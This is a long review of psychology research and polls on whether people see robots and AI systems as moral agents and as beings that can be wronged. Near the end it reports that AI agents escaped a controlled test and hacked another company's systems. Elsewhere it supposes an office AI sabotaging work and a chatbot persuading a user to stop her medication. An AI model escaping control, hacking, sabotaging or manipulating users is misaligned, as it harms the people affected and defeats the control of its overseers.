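A defender of typecasting can reply that Corion did nothing right or wrong. Turning itself on and reading about the weather shows general agency, but Gray and Wegner predicted a trade-off only for moral agency. In their Study 4, whether Jeffrey took the lead in booking flights made no reliable difference to how much pain people thought he felt.

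This is a good reply to the Corion experiments. It also applies to the effect of autonomy in the conjoint experiment and the link between planning ability and moral patiency in the 2025 survey. But a defender of typecasting who uses this reply can't also count the ratings of robots' and doctors' general agency as evidence for it.

People don't completely separate the two kinds of agency. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people who thought an AI was better at planning and self-control also thought it had more moral agency. Describing Corion as autonomous therefore probably made it seem somewhat more of a moral agent, which on the typecasting view should have reduced its perceived patiency. Any such reduction must have been small, or the gain in perceived mind must have been large enough to offset it.

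The reply doesn't work against the experiment on mistreated robots, because Banks and colleagues measured perceived moral agency itself. A defender of typecasting would have to say that the correlation reflects differences between participants. Someone who is generous to robots will rate them highly on everything, but might still rate a robot's capacity to suffer slightly lower after learning that it had done something heroic. The experiment can't rule this out, because the robot in it was the one being mistreated.

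In the conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues, people thought it was worse to harm an AI that acts on its sense of right and wrong than one that doesn't. Differences in participants' generosity can't explain this result either, because the experiment assigned moral judgment to the artificial beings at random, so generous and ungenerous participants saw it equally often. A well-meaning machine also isn't an exception to typecasting, since the theory is supposed to cover saints as well as villains.

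A defender could object that the 2024 question was about the wrongness of harm, not sensitivity to pain. Someone might want to protect a conscientious robot as they would a good doctor, without believing that it feels more pain. When the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked the AI with features that made it seem more human. That could mean they thought it deserved more protection or that they thought it felt more pain. To settle this, someone would have to repeat the experiment and ask which of the two beings would suffer more.

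## Why studies find opposite relations

The three accounts conflict less than their results suggest. Researchers asked about different sets of characters and used "agency" and "patiency" for different judgments, and either difference can turn a positive relation between agency and patiency into a negative one. The accounts still conflict on some points, especially whether people who do good seem harder to hurt. But no published experiment seems to have tested all three on the same characters with the same questions.

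### How the choice of characters sets the sign

Gray and Wegner suggested turning the chart from the 2007 mind survey by 45 degrees. The algebra behind that suggestion shows why the choice of characters matters so much. Let A be a character's rating for agency and E its rating for experience. The two new axes are:

M = (A + E)/√2

D = (A − E)/√2

M is overall mind, and D is role, which is positive for a doer and negative for a feeler. Solving for the original ratings gives A = (M + D)/√2 and E = (M − D)/√2.

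The covariance of A and E is positive if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on it. Substituting the expressions above gives:

cov(A, E) = ½ [Var M − cov(M, D) + cov(D, M) − Var D] = (Var M − Var D)/2

Var M and Var D are the variances, which measure how widely the characters spread along each axis. The two middle terms cancel, so agency and experience are positively correlated when the characters differ more in overall mind than in role, and negatively correlated when the reverse is true.

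The following ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented:

| Character | Agency | Experience | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog | 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| Adult | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Orphan | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Teacher | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Hero | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

A researcher who asks only about the stone, the robot, the dog and the adult gets Var M = 7.25 and Var D = 0.25, so the covariance is 3.5 and the correlation is about .94. A researcher who asks only about the orphan, the teacher and the hero gets Var M = 0, because their sums are all 10, and the correlation is exactly −1. The same participants could produce both results without changing their minds about anyone. Across all seven characters, the correlation is about .76, which hides the trade-off among the orphan, the teacher and the hero.

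Real studies differ in the same way. The characters in the 2007 survey ranged from a dead woman to healthy adults. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014), as cited by Khamitov and colleagues, reports a reanalysis of the survey's data in which agency and experience correlated at .90. Gray and Wegner's 14 characters were all human, and blame or praise correlated with pain at −.67.

When both ratings are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the variance of overall mind (M) is 1 + r and the variance of role (D) is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the ratings. For the characters in the 2007 survey, the variance in overall mind was then 19 times the variance in role. For the 14 people, the variance in role was about five times the variance in overall mind. "Mind" is a loose label for this second group because the ratings were of blame and pain.

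The survey by Ladak and colleagues shows some of both patterns. Across all 26 entities, agency scores ran from 4 out of 100 for a rock to 94 for an adult human, and experience scores from 4 for a plate to 97 for the adult. Ranges that wide make a positive correlation hard to avoid. The 14 AI systems' scores were much closer together, and the robotic puppy Jennie scored lowest among them on agency (22) and highest on experience (17).

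### One wrongdoer, several measures

Changing the questions can reverse the result even when the character stays the same. Suppose Tom loses his temper in a queue and breaks a stranger's nose. These invented ratings show how someone might see him before and after hearing about it:

| Question (1 to 7) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How much blame does Tom deserve? | 1 | 6 |
| How well can he control himself? | 5 | 2 |
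| How well can he plan? | 5 | 5 |
| How much would a burn hurt him? | 5 | 5 |
| How much does he deserve protection? | 6 | 4 |

The same opinion of Tom can produce three different but consistent findings, depending on how researchers measure agency and patiency. A researcher who measures agency by blame and patiency by deserved protection will report that agency rose as patiency fell, as typecasting predicts. One who measures agency by self-control instead will report that both fell, as the dehumanisation account predicts. One who compares blame with how much a burn would hurt Tom will find no relation.

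Manoli and colleagues found that sabotage raised their office assistant's "negative moral agency" but lowered both its "positive moral agency" and its patiency. They also used an older scale of moral agency by Banks. In their first study, the human assistant's scores on that scale rose with positive moral agency (r = .64) and fell with negative moral agency (r = −.58), so the saboteur would probably count as less of a moral agent on the older scale.

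Gray and Wegner's comparison of an executive and a psychopath has the same ambiguity. Participants thought the executive was more powerful, less capable of evil and more likely to be murdered. Greater agency therefore went with a lower perceived chance of being murdered if agency means capacity for evil, but with a higher one if it means power.

Khamitov and colleagues consider whether typecasting might still hold if it were only about power. In a 2010 experiment by Gray, people who had written about a character harming someone held up a weight for longer than people who had written about a character doing some work. However, feeling strong after writing about harm is different from thinking that a harmful person is powerful. As Khamitov and colleagues point out, it can take more strength of will to refrain from hurting someone than to hurt them.

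Blame is also an unreliable guide to how much mind people see in a wrongdoer. *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, a commentary on the 2012 paper by Gray, Young and Waytz, argues that in some situations neither agency nor harm, as usually defined, seems necessary for people to assign blame. In Gray and Wegner's list of 14 people, those who seemed to deserve more blame or praise also seemed to think more before acting (r = .80). But the list included many political and religious leaders, and a list of drunk drivers and bar-room brawlers might well have produced the opposite result.

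The measures of patiency differ just as much. Someone can be easy to take advantage of without being especially sensitive to pain. Gray and Wegner's participants rated each of the 14 people on both, and the two ratings correlated at .69, which means that they shared only about half of their variation.

Deserving protection is even less closely tied to feeling pain. In Ladak and colleagues' survey, people thought a river had almost no capacity to feel, yet they gave it more moral concern than they gave any of the AI systems. Piazza and colleagues found that an animal's harmfulness lowered its moral standing independently of its intelligence and capacity for pain and pleasure. They attribute this mainly to concern for human welfare. So people could think a wolf and a sheep feel pain equally and still care more about protecting the sheep.

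These differences explain much of the apparent conflict between typecasting and dehumanisation. An onlooker could think that a mugger deserves a lot of blame, has little self-control, feels a burn slightly less than other people, and has forfeited some of his claim to protection. These beliefs together fit everything Gray and Wegner measured in wrongdoers and everything Khamitov and colleagues measured.

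### Comparing two people or rating one at a time

The form of the question matters too. Gray and Wegner's scale from "Definitely Michael" to "Definitely Jeffrey" measures how sure people are about who felt more pain, but gives little information about the size of the difference. A participant who is certain that the coffee hurt Michael very slightly more should answer "Definitely Michael".

Suppose everyone believes that Michael's pain is 5.1 out of 7 and Jeffrey's is 5.0. Asking people to compare the two men could reveal this with a few dozen participants, because they would all say Michael feels more pain. If separate groups rated each man, and individual ratings had a typical standard deviation of 1.5, a researcher would need about 3,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two methods could therefore seem to contradict each other when people do believe there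 is a difference but it is tiny.

Comparisons also remove two common sources of positive correlation. Michael and Jeffrey are both ordinary men, so they hardly differ in how much mind they have overall. And a participant who gives everyone high ratings can't give both men the higher rating. That habit can still affect separate ratings. In their last experiment, Khamitov and colleagues also asked about the mugger's capacity for experience. Participants who rated his agency higher also rated his experience higher (r = .62), which may be partly because some of them used the top of every scale.

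This can't be the whole explanation, though, because separate ratings in the 2009 train story also matched what typecasting predicts. And in Ladak, Harris and Anthis's 2024 experiment, participants who had to choose between artificial beings favoured protecting the more autonomous one.

### Ratings with no room to fall

A loss of perceived feeling is also harder to detect in machines, because people credit them with so little to begin with. On Ladak and colleagues' 100-point scale, the AI systems' perceived capacity to feel ranged from 4.86 for a Roomba to 16.87 for Jennie, while a dinner plate scored 3.64. If becoming a moral agent lowered any character's score by a tenth, an adult human would lose nearly ten points and the Roomba about half a point. Detecting the Roomba's loss would require an enormous sample.

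Increases are harder to detect in humans. A story that makes a robot seem more alive can raise its score a lot, but an adult's score that starts at 97 can barely rise. So on questions about the basic capacity to feel, studies of humans are better at detecting decreases and studies of machines are better at detecting increases, regardless of what people actually believe.

Questions about deserved treatment are less prone to this problem. Manoli and colleagues' artificial assistant started above the middle of the scale, so its score had plenty of room to drop. A researcher could therefore find that misconduct lowers an AI's standing but not its perceived feeling, only because the feeling score was already close to zero.

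### Why a correlation can't settle the causal question

Perceived moral agency and experience can correlate positively across characters even when raising a character's perceived moral agency lowers its perceived experience. Take the invented stone, robot, dog and adult again, and let A now stand for moral agency. Suppose the robot, the dog and the adult each rescue a child, and each gains one point for moral agency and loses one for experience. The correlation across the four characters falls only from .94 to .86, even though all three rescuers have been typecast.

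A negative correlation can't establish a trade-off either, since the characters may also differ in age or toughness. To test whether moral agency itself matters, a researcher would have to tell only some participants that the teacher once saved a life and see whether they think a burn hurts him less than the others do. If his pain rating stays at 5, there is no causal trade-off in his case, even though the correlation across the orphan, the teacher and the hero is exactly −1.

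### An experiment that could decide between the accounts

A decisive experiment would change only the moral quality of a character's actions, then measure judgments about pain and deserved protection separately. It would need six versions of one story to cover good, bad and neutral actions by both a human and an AI.

For example, the main character could be a night clerk at a hospital pharmacy, either a woman or a robot with heat-sensitive hands. The hospital forbids clerks to alter its dosing software, but the clerk secretly spends a week altering it. In the good version, the change prevents dangerous overdoses. In the bad version, it causes them, as the clerk intended. In the neutral version, it only changes the order in which drugs appear on the screen. The planning, patience and risk of dismissal are the same in all three versions, so toughness and intelligence shouldn't explain any difference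 between them. A month later, someone spills scalding coffee on the clerk's hand.

Each participant would read one version and answer two questions in random order: how much the burn hurt, and how important it would have been to protect the clerk from it. They would also rate blame or praise, and mental abilities such as memory and planning. The ability ratings would not include statements about knowing right from wrong. Every robot version would include the same description of the robot's ability to feel. The researchers would adjust this description in a pilot study until the neutral robot scored near the middle of the scale.

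The table shows what each account predicts compared with the neutral clerk of the same kind:

| Clerk | Conduct | Rating | Typecasting | Dehumanisation | Rising together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Good | Pain | lower | same | same |
| Human | Good | Protection | lower | same or higher | same |
| Human | Bad | Pain | lower | same or lower | same |
| Human | Bad | Protection | lower | lower | same |
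| AI | Good | Pain | lower | same | same or higher |
| AI | Good | Protection | lower | same or higher | same or higher |
| AI | Bad | Pain | lower | same or lower | same or higher |
| AI | Bad | Protection | lower | lower | same or higher |

The neutral clerks are the baseline, so none of the accounts predicts a change for them. The predictions in the last column depend on whether people treat a robot's moral or immoral choice as a further sign of mind. If people have already judged from the description how much mind the robot has, its conduct should make no difference. Nobody doubts that the human clerk has a mind, so her conduct shouldn't add anything in either case.

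A stronger version of the dehumanisation account holds that wrongdoers lose standing because they seem less capable. If participants accept that the poisoner is as clever and self-controlled as the neutral clerk, this version predicts that she will lose little protection. If they rate her mental abilities lower despite identical planning, that would be good evidence for dehumanisation.

The most informative result would be how severe the good human clerk's pain seems, because only typecasting predicts that it will seem milder. Manoli and colleagues' comparison of a saboteur with a neutral assistant resembles the bad and neutral conditions of the experiment. But their saboteur devised a scheme while the neutral assistant followed standard procedure, so the two also differed in how much planning they did.

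In their studies, they excluded roughly 18% of recruits, mainly for misidentifying whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The pharmacy experiment would need about 390 usable participants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2) between any two versions. If a similar share were excluded, that would mean recruiting around 2,900 people in all.

The results might not favour a single account. People could think that the burn hurts the life-saving clerk less but that protecting her matters more. Typecasting would then correctly predict how sensitive she seems but not how much moral standing people give her, and a study that averaged the two ratings into one patiency score might find no effect.

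## When a robot or AI is the one harmed

The typecasting hypothesis also predicts that people will see a robot that has been attacked as more able to feel, and as less to blame if it later does something wrong. Several experiments on the first prediction suggest that an attack makes people slightly less sure that a robot can't feel pain, but may not change what other mental abilities they think it has.

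Dyadic completion, the tendency to fill in a missing culprit or victim, predicts the same gain in perceived feeling. Someone who sees a man deliberately smash a robot sees a wrongdoer but no obvious victim, because people normally think robots feel almost nothing. Attributing a mind to the robot would make it the victim. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* that many people expressed sympathy on social media in 2015 after hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, was found beheaded in a Philadelphia park. But sympathy is weak evidence that anyone thought hitchBOT had suffered, since people can also feel sad about a smashed statue.

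### The harm-made mind

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, tested the prediction with victims that have little or no consciousness. In four experiments, intentional harm to a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse led people to attribute more mind to the victim. Ward and colleagues conclude that when people see an apparent wrong, they assume someone must be there to experience it.

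The robot in the story, George, can make several thousand movements and can detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear. In one version, its caretaker, Dr Richardson, regularly oils its circuits. In the other, Richardson envies George's creator and regularly stabs a scalpel into the robot's sensors. Readers might infer from the scalpel version that George's sensors register damage, without giving George any moral role. But accidental harm did not have the same effect in the 2013 research, so the wrongdoer's intention seems to matter.

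According to Wieringa and colleagues, harm in those experiments made the victims seem more capable of feeling pain, which in turn raised both their perceived experience and their perceived agency. Typecasting also predicts that victims will seem more able to feel, but it predicts that they will seem less like moral agents. The rise in both experience and agency seems closer to the view that agency and patiency increase together, although mental agency isn't the same as moral agency.

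The fifth experiment had a conscious victim and produced the opposite result. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes its story about Sharon, a woman whose boss physically abuses her. People who read this story thought Sharon was less aware and less able to feel pain than people who read a version without the abuse thought she was. Ward and colleagues connect this to earlier research on dehumanisation. The result is compatible with dyadic completion, because Sharon already has a mind and people don't need to attribute one to her to complete the dyad. It fits less well with typecasting, which predicts that human victims will seem more sensitive to pain.

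### George again, with larger samples

Wieringa and colleagues repeated the robot experiment twice, with 429 and then 677 participants, and registered their plans in advance. They added a version of George with no emotional abilities. In the second experiment, they also made Richardson the robot's creator, who stabs it because he is bored with maintaining it. This made it clearer that he meant to harm George and not a rival. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that George can experience pain:

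| Experiment and robot | Richardson stabs George | Richardson oils George |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with emotional abilities | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| 1, without emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| 2, with emotional abilities | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| 2, without emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The stabbing raised the ratings only slightly in both experiments (partial η² = .01 and .02, or roughly d = 0.24 and 0.29). The smallest effect in the 2013 paper was d = 0.38. George's emotional abilities had a much larger effect (partial η² = .08 and .14). Every average was below 3, so participants still mostly denied that George can feel pain, though less firmly.

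Participants then rated George on 18 other mental capacities, such as fear and planning. The stabbing made no reliable difference to their average rating, which was 0.05 points lower in the first experiment and 0.01 lower in the second. The broader increase in perceived mind reported in 2013 therefore did not replicate.

Wieringa and colleagues nevertheless argue that harm made people both humanise and dehumanise the robot. In their mediation analysis, harm raised perceived mind indirectly, through pain (by 0.13 and 0.20 points), and lowered it directly by a similar amount (0.18 and 0.21). The negative direct effect means that among participants who gave George the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing rated the rest of its mind lower.

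This could happen even if nobody dehumanised George. Suppose the stabbing story raises everyone's rating of his pain by one point and changes nothing else. A participant who gives a 2 after the stabbing story would have given a 1 after the oiling story. She is more sceptical about robot minds than someone who gives a 2 after the oiling story, so she will probably rate the robot's other capacities lower too. Comparing these two people makes the stabbing appear to lower George's perceived mind, even though it changed only the pain ratings. The simplest reading of both experiments is therefore that the story affected what people said about pain and little else.

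### Burned faces

Swiderska and Küster (2018), in *Avatars in Pain*, used images instead of written stories. They showed people robotic and human-like avatars, some with a facial wound. People saw more mind in the wounded avatars, although Wieringa and colleagues describe the effect in such studies as much smaller than the one found in 2013.

Two years later, the same psychologists varied the victim's injury separately from the intentions of the person facing it. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) showed each of 253 participants one of eight images of an avatar. The avatar was human or robotic, its face was burned or unburned, and a hand either pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower. Its expression was neutral in every image.

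The table gives the size of each effect as partial η², and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Rating | Burn or no burn | Taser or flower | Human or robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar's capacity for pain | .04 | n.s. | .35 |
| Avatar's experience | .03 | n.s. | .37 |
| Avatar's emotions, such as distress | .03 | n.s. | .13 |
| Participant's empathy for the avatar | .04 | n.s. | .25 |
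| Avatar as an object or a means to an end | n.s. | .15 | .11 |
| How right or wrong the gesture is | n.s. | .25 | n.s. |

The experience scale covered personality, desire, feelings, emotions, pleasure, hunger, fear and two kinds of consciousness. Küster and Swiderska left out agency because they regard it as a property of moral agents. The study therefore can't show whether people see victims as less able to think or plan.

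They conclude that visible harm increased perceived mind for both kinds of avatar, but the evidence is weaker for the robot. Averaged over the two gestures, the burn raised the human avatar's experience score from 4.12 to 4.90 out of 7, but the robot's only from 2.13 to 2.35. If the eight groups were about equal in size, the robot's small increase could easily be due to chance. The effect of the burn did not differ reliably between the two avatars, so it may still exist for robots. The increase for the human avatar is the opposite of the result for Sharon, whose mistreatment made her seem less able to feel.

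The type of gesture made no reliable difference to perceived experience. Dyadic completion predicts this, because a person who receives a flower is as much a moral patient as a person who faces a taser. But every image included a hand, so the study can't show whether people see more mind in an avatar when a moral agent is present. The images also didn't show who had caused the burn, so people may have seen more feeling in the burned faces because they looked injured, whether or not anyone had wronged them.

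### Insults, exclusion and theft

People can think of many ways to mistreat a robot besides stabbing or burning it. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), Jaime Banks collected short stories from 442 American adults. Each watched one of three robots introduce itself as Ray, then imagined humans treating Ray well or badly. The prompts covered six moral domains.

When asked what harmful treatment would look like, people most often described physical attacks such as kicking (131 mentions). They also described verbal attacks (54), such as calling Ray a can opener, and treating it as an object (51), for example by selling its parts for scrap. In stories about unfair treatment, people often excluded Ray. In one, a restaurant hostess looks at a group of three humans and a robot and asks whether they need a table for three.

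These stories show that people can imagine a robot as a victim, but not how many believe a robot could be one. The prompts told participants to describe mistreatment, and Banks excluded answers that rejected the premise entirely.

There are fewer ways to harm an AI system without a body, but people can still copy its work without permission. In *Can AI Be a Moral Victim?*, Choung and Kim (2026) asked participants to judge the reuse of a manuscript whose original author was a human, an AI system or an AI agent with a human-like name. The participants were students at a large American university, according to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, and they judged a hypothetical writer rather than their own conduct. They thought copying from an AI was less unethical, less like plagiarism and less of a reason to feel guilty than copying from a human.

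A mediation analysis pointed to two reasons. Participants thought the AI was less capable of suffering harm, and they gave the writer who copied it more ownership of the result. The AI's human-like name affected moral judgments indirectly, by reducing the ownership they gave the writer. It doesn't seem to have worked by making the AI more of a victim. As in the dehumanisation studies, though, the analysis can't establish which judgment came first.

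Some students use the lack of a victim as an excuse for copying from AI. In interviews for *It's OK Because* (2026), a few participants said that pasting AI-generated text into their work was not an ethical problem because it harmed no other human. Others argued that AI combines information from many places, so there is no particular author to plagiarise.

Brake, Lee and Friedman found a more complicated pattern in five experiments with 1,705 participants, published in *Open Mind*. In their scenario, a poet enters a contest with an uncredited poem from a friend, ChatGPT or a little-known poetry blog. In the first three experiments, people thought copying the blog was worst and saw little difference between copying the friend and copying ChatGPT. If plagiarism were wrong only because it harms the author, copying a friend should have seemed clearly worse than copying a machine. People may also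 object to the poet gaining credit he didn't earn, or they may assume that a friend wouldn't mind.

The last two experiments tested what happens when the source refuses permission. A refusal from the friend or the blog made the copying seem worse, but a refusal from ChatGPT did not. This difference is better evidence about patiency than the overall level of condemnation, since ignoring a refusal is a way of wronging the one who refused. People apparently didn't think ChatGPT could be wronged in this way, even though they still condemned the poet.

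### Blame after mistreatment

The second prediction is that people will blame a mistreated machine less for a wrong it later commits. Gray and Wegner found this for human victims in 2011. The experiments on George, the burned avatars and copied text provide no direct evidence for this half of the hypothesis, which concerns a victim's moral agency, because none of them measured how much blame people would give the victim for something it did afterwards.

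The closest evidence comes from Wieringa and colleagues, who had participants rate George's agency, such as its ability to make plans. The stabbing changed the average rating by only about a tenth of a point in the first experiment and by less in the second. But people can think a robot plans badly and still blame it, as they can with an impulsive human culprit.

The typecasting account predicts that people will blame George less after months of abuse. But if agency and patiency rise together, seeing more of a mind in George could make people hold it more responsible. The dehumanisation account, as Khamitov and colleagues tested it, is about the effects of bad conduct, so it makes no clear prediction about a robot that has only been mistreated.

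An experiment on this would need mistreatment that leaves the robot undamaged. If Richardson has stabbed George's sensors, people could excuse a later mistake as a malfunction. Suppose instead that the laboratory's staff mock George every day, and George later repeats a visitor's secret to a room full of strangers. The visitor had no part in the mockery, so people couldn't excuse George by saying she provoked it. The researchers would also have to ask participants about the staff separately, since they might blame George less because they think the staff taught it to behave badly.

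### More mind or more protection?

People can see more mind in a harmed robot without thinking it deserves more protection. In Wieringa and colleagues' experiments, participants thought the version of George with emotional abilities was more capable of pain than the version without them, but they did not reliably judge stabbing it to be more wrong. Their average judgments of wrongness were higher for the emotional version both times, so a small difference may exist.

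People also condemn attacks on robots that they think feel almost nothing. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), participants rated the stabbing at 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, and the oiling at about 5.1 in both. The difference was very large (partial η² = .55 and .49), though the stabbing barely affected perceived pain. In the second experiment, Richardson had created the robot himself, so damage to someone else's property can't fully explain the condemnation.

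Küster and Swiderska's participants still disapproved more when the victim was human. They rated pointing a taser at the human avatar at 2.29 on a similar scale, and pointing it at the robot at 3.63, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The burn raised perceived pain but made no reliable difference to these ratings. However, participants were judging the gesture, and an existing burn has no obvious bearing on whether a new threat is wrong.

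People may condemn an attack on a robot because of what it suggests about the attacker. Participants who read that Richardson stabbed the robot George thought Richardson was much less kind and helpful in general than did those who read that he oiled it (partial η² = .36 and .22). Someone who objects to the stabbing as a sign of cruelty is judging Richardson, and may give no weight to George's interests. They might not object if a technician switched George off for good without any sign of cruelty.

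## What this means for public judgments of AI standing

Few Americans believe that today's AI systems can feel, but many aren't sure, and support for AI rights varies a lot with how pollsters ask about them. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the 2024 wave of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run since 2021. *Poll: Americans reject legal rights, 'personhood' for AI* (The Lion, 2026) describes a poll of registered voters on AI rights that the news service The Center Square commissioned. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* covers a narrower group.

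| Question | Date | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? (AIMS) | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099 US adults | yes 17%, no 45%, not sure 38% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? (AIMS) | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099 US adults | yes 35%, no 25%, not sure 40% |
| Which view of legal rights for AI is closest to yours? (Verasight) | Sept 2025 | 353 US adults who use AI for mental health | limited rights 38%, no rights 34%, eventually human-like rights 8%, not sure 20% |
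| Should AI always be a tool under human control, or should advanced AI eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood? (The Center Square) | June 2026 | registered voters, in a poll of 2,585 people | always a tool 77%, eligible 11%, not sure 12% |

The two results on rights conflict less than they seem to. The Center Square's question had no good answer for someone who wants AI to stay under human control but would forbid cruelty to it. People can own dogs and still go to prison for torturing them, so some of the 77% may likewise think that an AI could be wronged. Verasight offered "limited rights" as a middle option, and it was the most popular answer. But all of Verasight's respondents used AI for mental health, so the gap may also reflect who was surveyed.

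Answers to questions about feeling are just as sensitive to wording. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* describes a survey in which 45% of 1,202 US participants thought that AI could never become conscious, while in AIMS 25% thought sentient AI was impossible. "Conscious" may suggest a richer inner life than "sentient" does, or the samples may differ. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68% of 1,000 Americans agreed that non-human entities have feelings, but this result is less useful because anyone who thinks dogs have feelings could agree, whatever they think of robots.

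Belief in sentient AI doesn't seem to be growing quickly. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that about one in five Americans in 2023 thought some AI was already sentient. The 2024 figure was similar. People did attribute more mind to AI and show more moral concern for its welfare in 2023 than in 2021, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026). Support for banning the development of sentient AI also rose, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. That isn't a clear sign of concern for AI, because people could support a ban because they fear sentient machines or because they want to spare them a miserable existence.

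Many experiments on AI minds recruit through Prolific, an online platform whose users seem less sympathetic to AI than the wider public. When the Sentience Institute put the 2024 questions to 1,510 of them, only 11% said sentient AI exists, and the sample as a whole showed less moral concern for AI. Comparisons within an experiment may still hold, since every group comes from the same pool, but the average ratings may understate how much consideration most people would give an AI.

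### Three situations

The three accounts make different predictions about an AI that works on its own, one that does serious wrong and one that keeps people company:

| Situation | Typecasting | Dehumanisation | Rising together | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous worker: patiency | same, or lower if its work is morally serious | same | higher | higher |
| Serious wrongdoer: patiency | lower | lower | same or higher | lower |
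| Companion with feelings: patiency | higher | no clear prediction | higher | higher |
| Companion with feelings: blame for harm | lower | no clear prediction | higher | slightly higher, from a correlation only |

Suppose a firm advertises an AI that runs its payroll without supervision. On the typecasting view, this shouldn't affect how easily people think the AI can be wronged, because running a payroll isn't a moral act. The experiments instead favour the view that the more agency people see in an AI, the more they think it can be wronged. Autonomy usually raised moral consideration in the Corion studies, and it made participants in the conjoint experiment more likely to protect an artificial being.

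It is unclear whether that would happen with a real AI worker. Corion took nobody's job, but in a spring survey of 1,099 Americans, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country (YouGov, 2026). Someone who fears for her salary may see the payroll AI's independence mainly as a threat.

Typecasting predicts that people will see an AI as harder to wrong especially if it makes morally serious decisions, such as which patients have surgery first. The conjoint experiment suggests the opposite, since participants most wanted to protect AIs that act on moral judgments. But those participants read about a conscientious AI, and they might feel differently about one that delayed their father's surgery.

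When an AI does wrong, typecasting and dehumanisation both predict that people will attribute less patiency to it, and good evidence supports this, at least in short stories. When an AI called Ezal committed sabotage in an office, people attributed less patiency to it and also rated AIs in general slightly lower.

Extending this to real offences is harder. Ezal wanted to excuse its own late work, which is a very human motive. An AI that breaks a rule during a technical task may have no motive that people recognise, so they may think it malfunctioned. They may also be less surprised by the offence. In the YouGov survey, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. People who already expect little of AI have less reason to change their minds when it behaves badly.

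Suppose a companion chatbot that often talks about its loneliness persuades a user to stop taking her medication. Every account that makes a prediction about patiency predicts that such talk will increase it, so blame is the more useful test. Typecasting predicts that people will blame this chatbot less than one that never mentioned feelings. If agency and patiency rise together, people will blame it more, because it seems to have more of a mind.

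There is fairly good evidence that people see an AI as more of a moral patient when it appears to have feelings. Expressing emotions had one of the largest effects in the conjoint experiment, and describing Corion as sentient raised moral consideration for AI in most comparisons. The evidence on blame is only correlational, so it doesn't show that perceived feeling causes blame. In the survey of 26 entities, participants who saw more experience in an AI also attributed slightly more moral agency to it, which is the opposite of what typecasting predicts.

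People who use AI companions may also differ from those who read about them. About one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support, according to a February survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center (2026). Among Verasight's respondents, 46% favoured limited or eventually human-like rights for advanced AI. Talking to a chatbot about their troubles may have made users more sympathetic to AI, but people who already thought AI understands them may also have been the most likely to try it.

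### The 2026 break-ins as a natural test

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, as The Straits Times reports in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Typecasting and dehumanisation both imply that such news would make people care less about how humans treat AI. If agency and patiency rise together, seeing AI systems act on their own might instead make some people wonder whether those systems can also feel. But no published poll or experiment seems to have measured concern for AI both before and after the break-in.

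Pollsters have mostly measured fear of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August poll was about the same size, the rise is within sampling error. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

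Fear of AI is a poor measure of moral concern for it, because the two don't seem to be opposites. In the October poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But in The Center Square's June poll, adults under 30 were the age group most open to AI rights, at 21%. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call AI bad for society (63% against 47%), but 11% of each party supported eventual rights. These figures come from different polls, so they can't show that the same young people hold both views. They are still a reason not to assume that sympathy for AI falls when fear of it rises.

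A before-and-after comparison is still possible. The Center Square asked its question the month before the break-in and could ask it again. If support for rights had fallen from 11% to 8%, two simple random samples of about 1,500 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The Sentience Institute's 2025 wave of AIMS could also serve as a baseline for more detailed questions about moral concern.

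Even a clear drop would be hard to attribute to the break-in, because other AI news could also have caused it. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another AI company, quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown.

In October, public discussion turned to the treatment of AI itself. On 8 October, Anthropic announced that it would prohibit sustained and needless cruelty towards its models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI*). Four days later, YouGov asked the British public whether chatbot companies should ban users for such behaviour. This question comes closer to measuring concern for AI than one about extinction does, but a single poll taken after the break-in can't show a change in that concern. People may also support a ban because they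 think cruelty is bad for the user.

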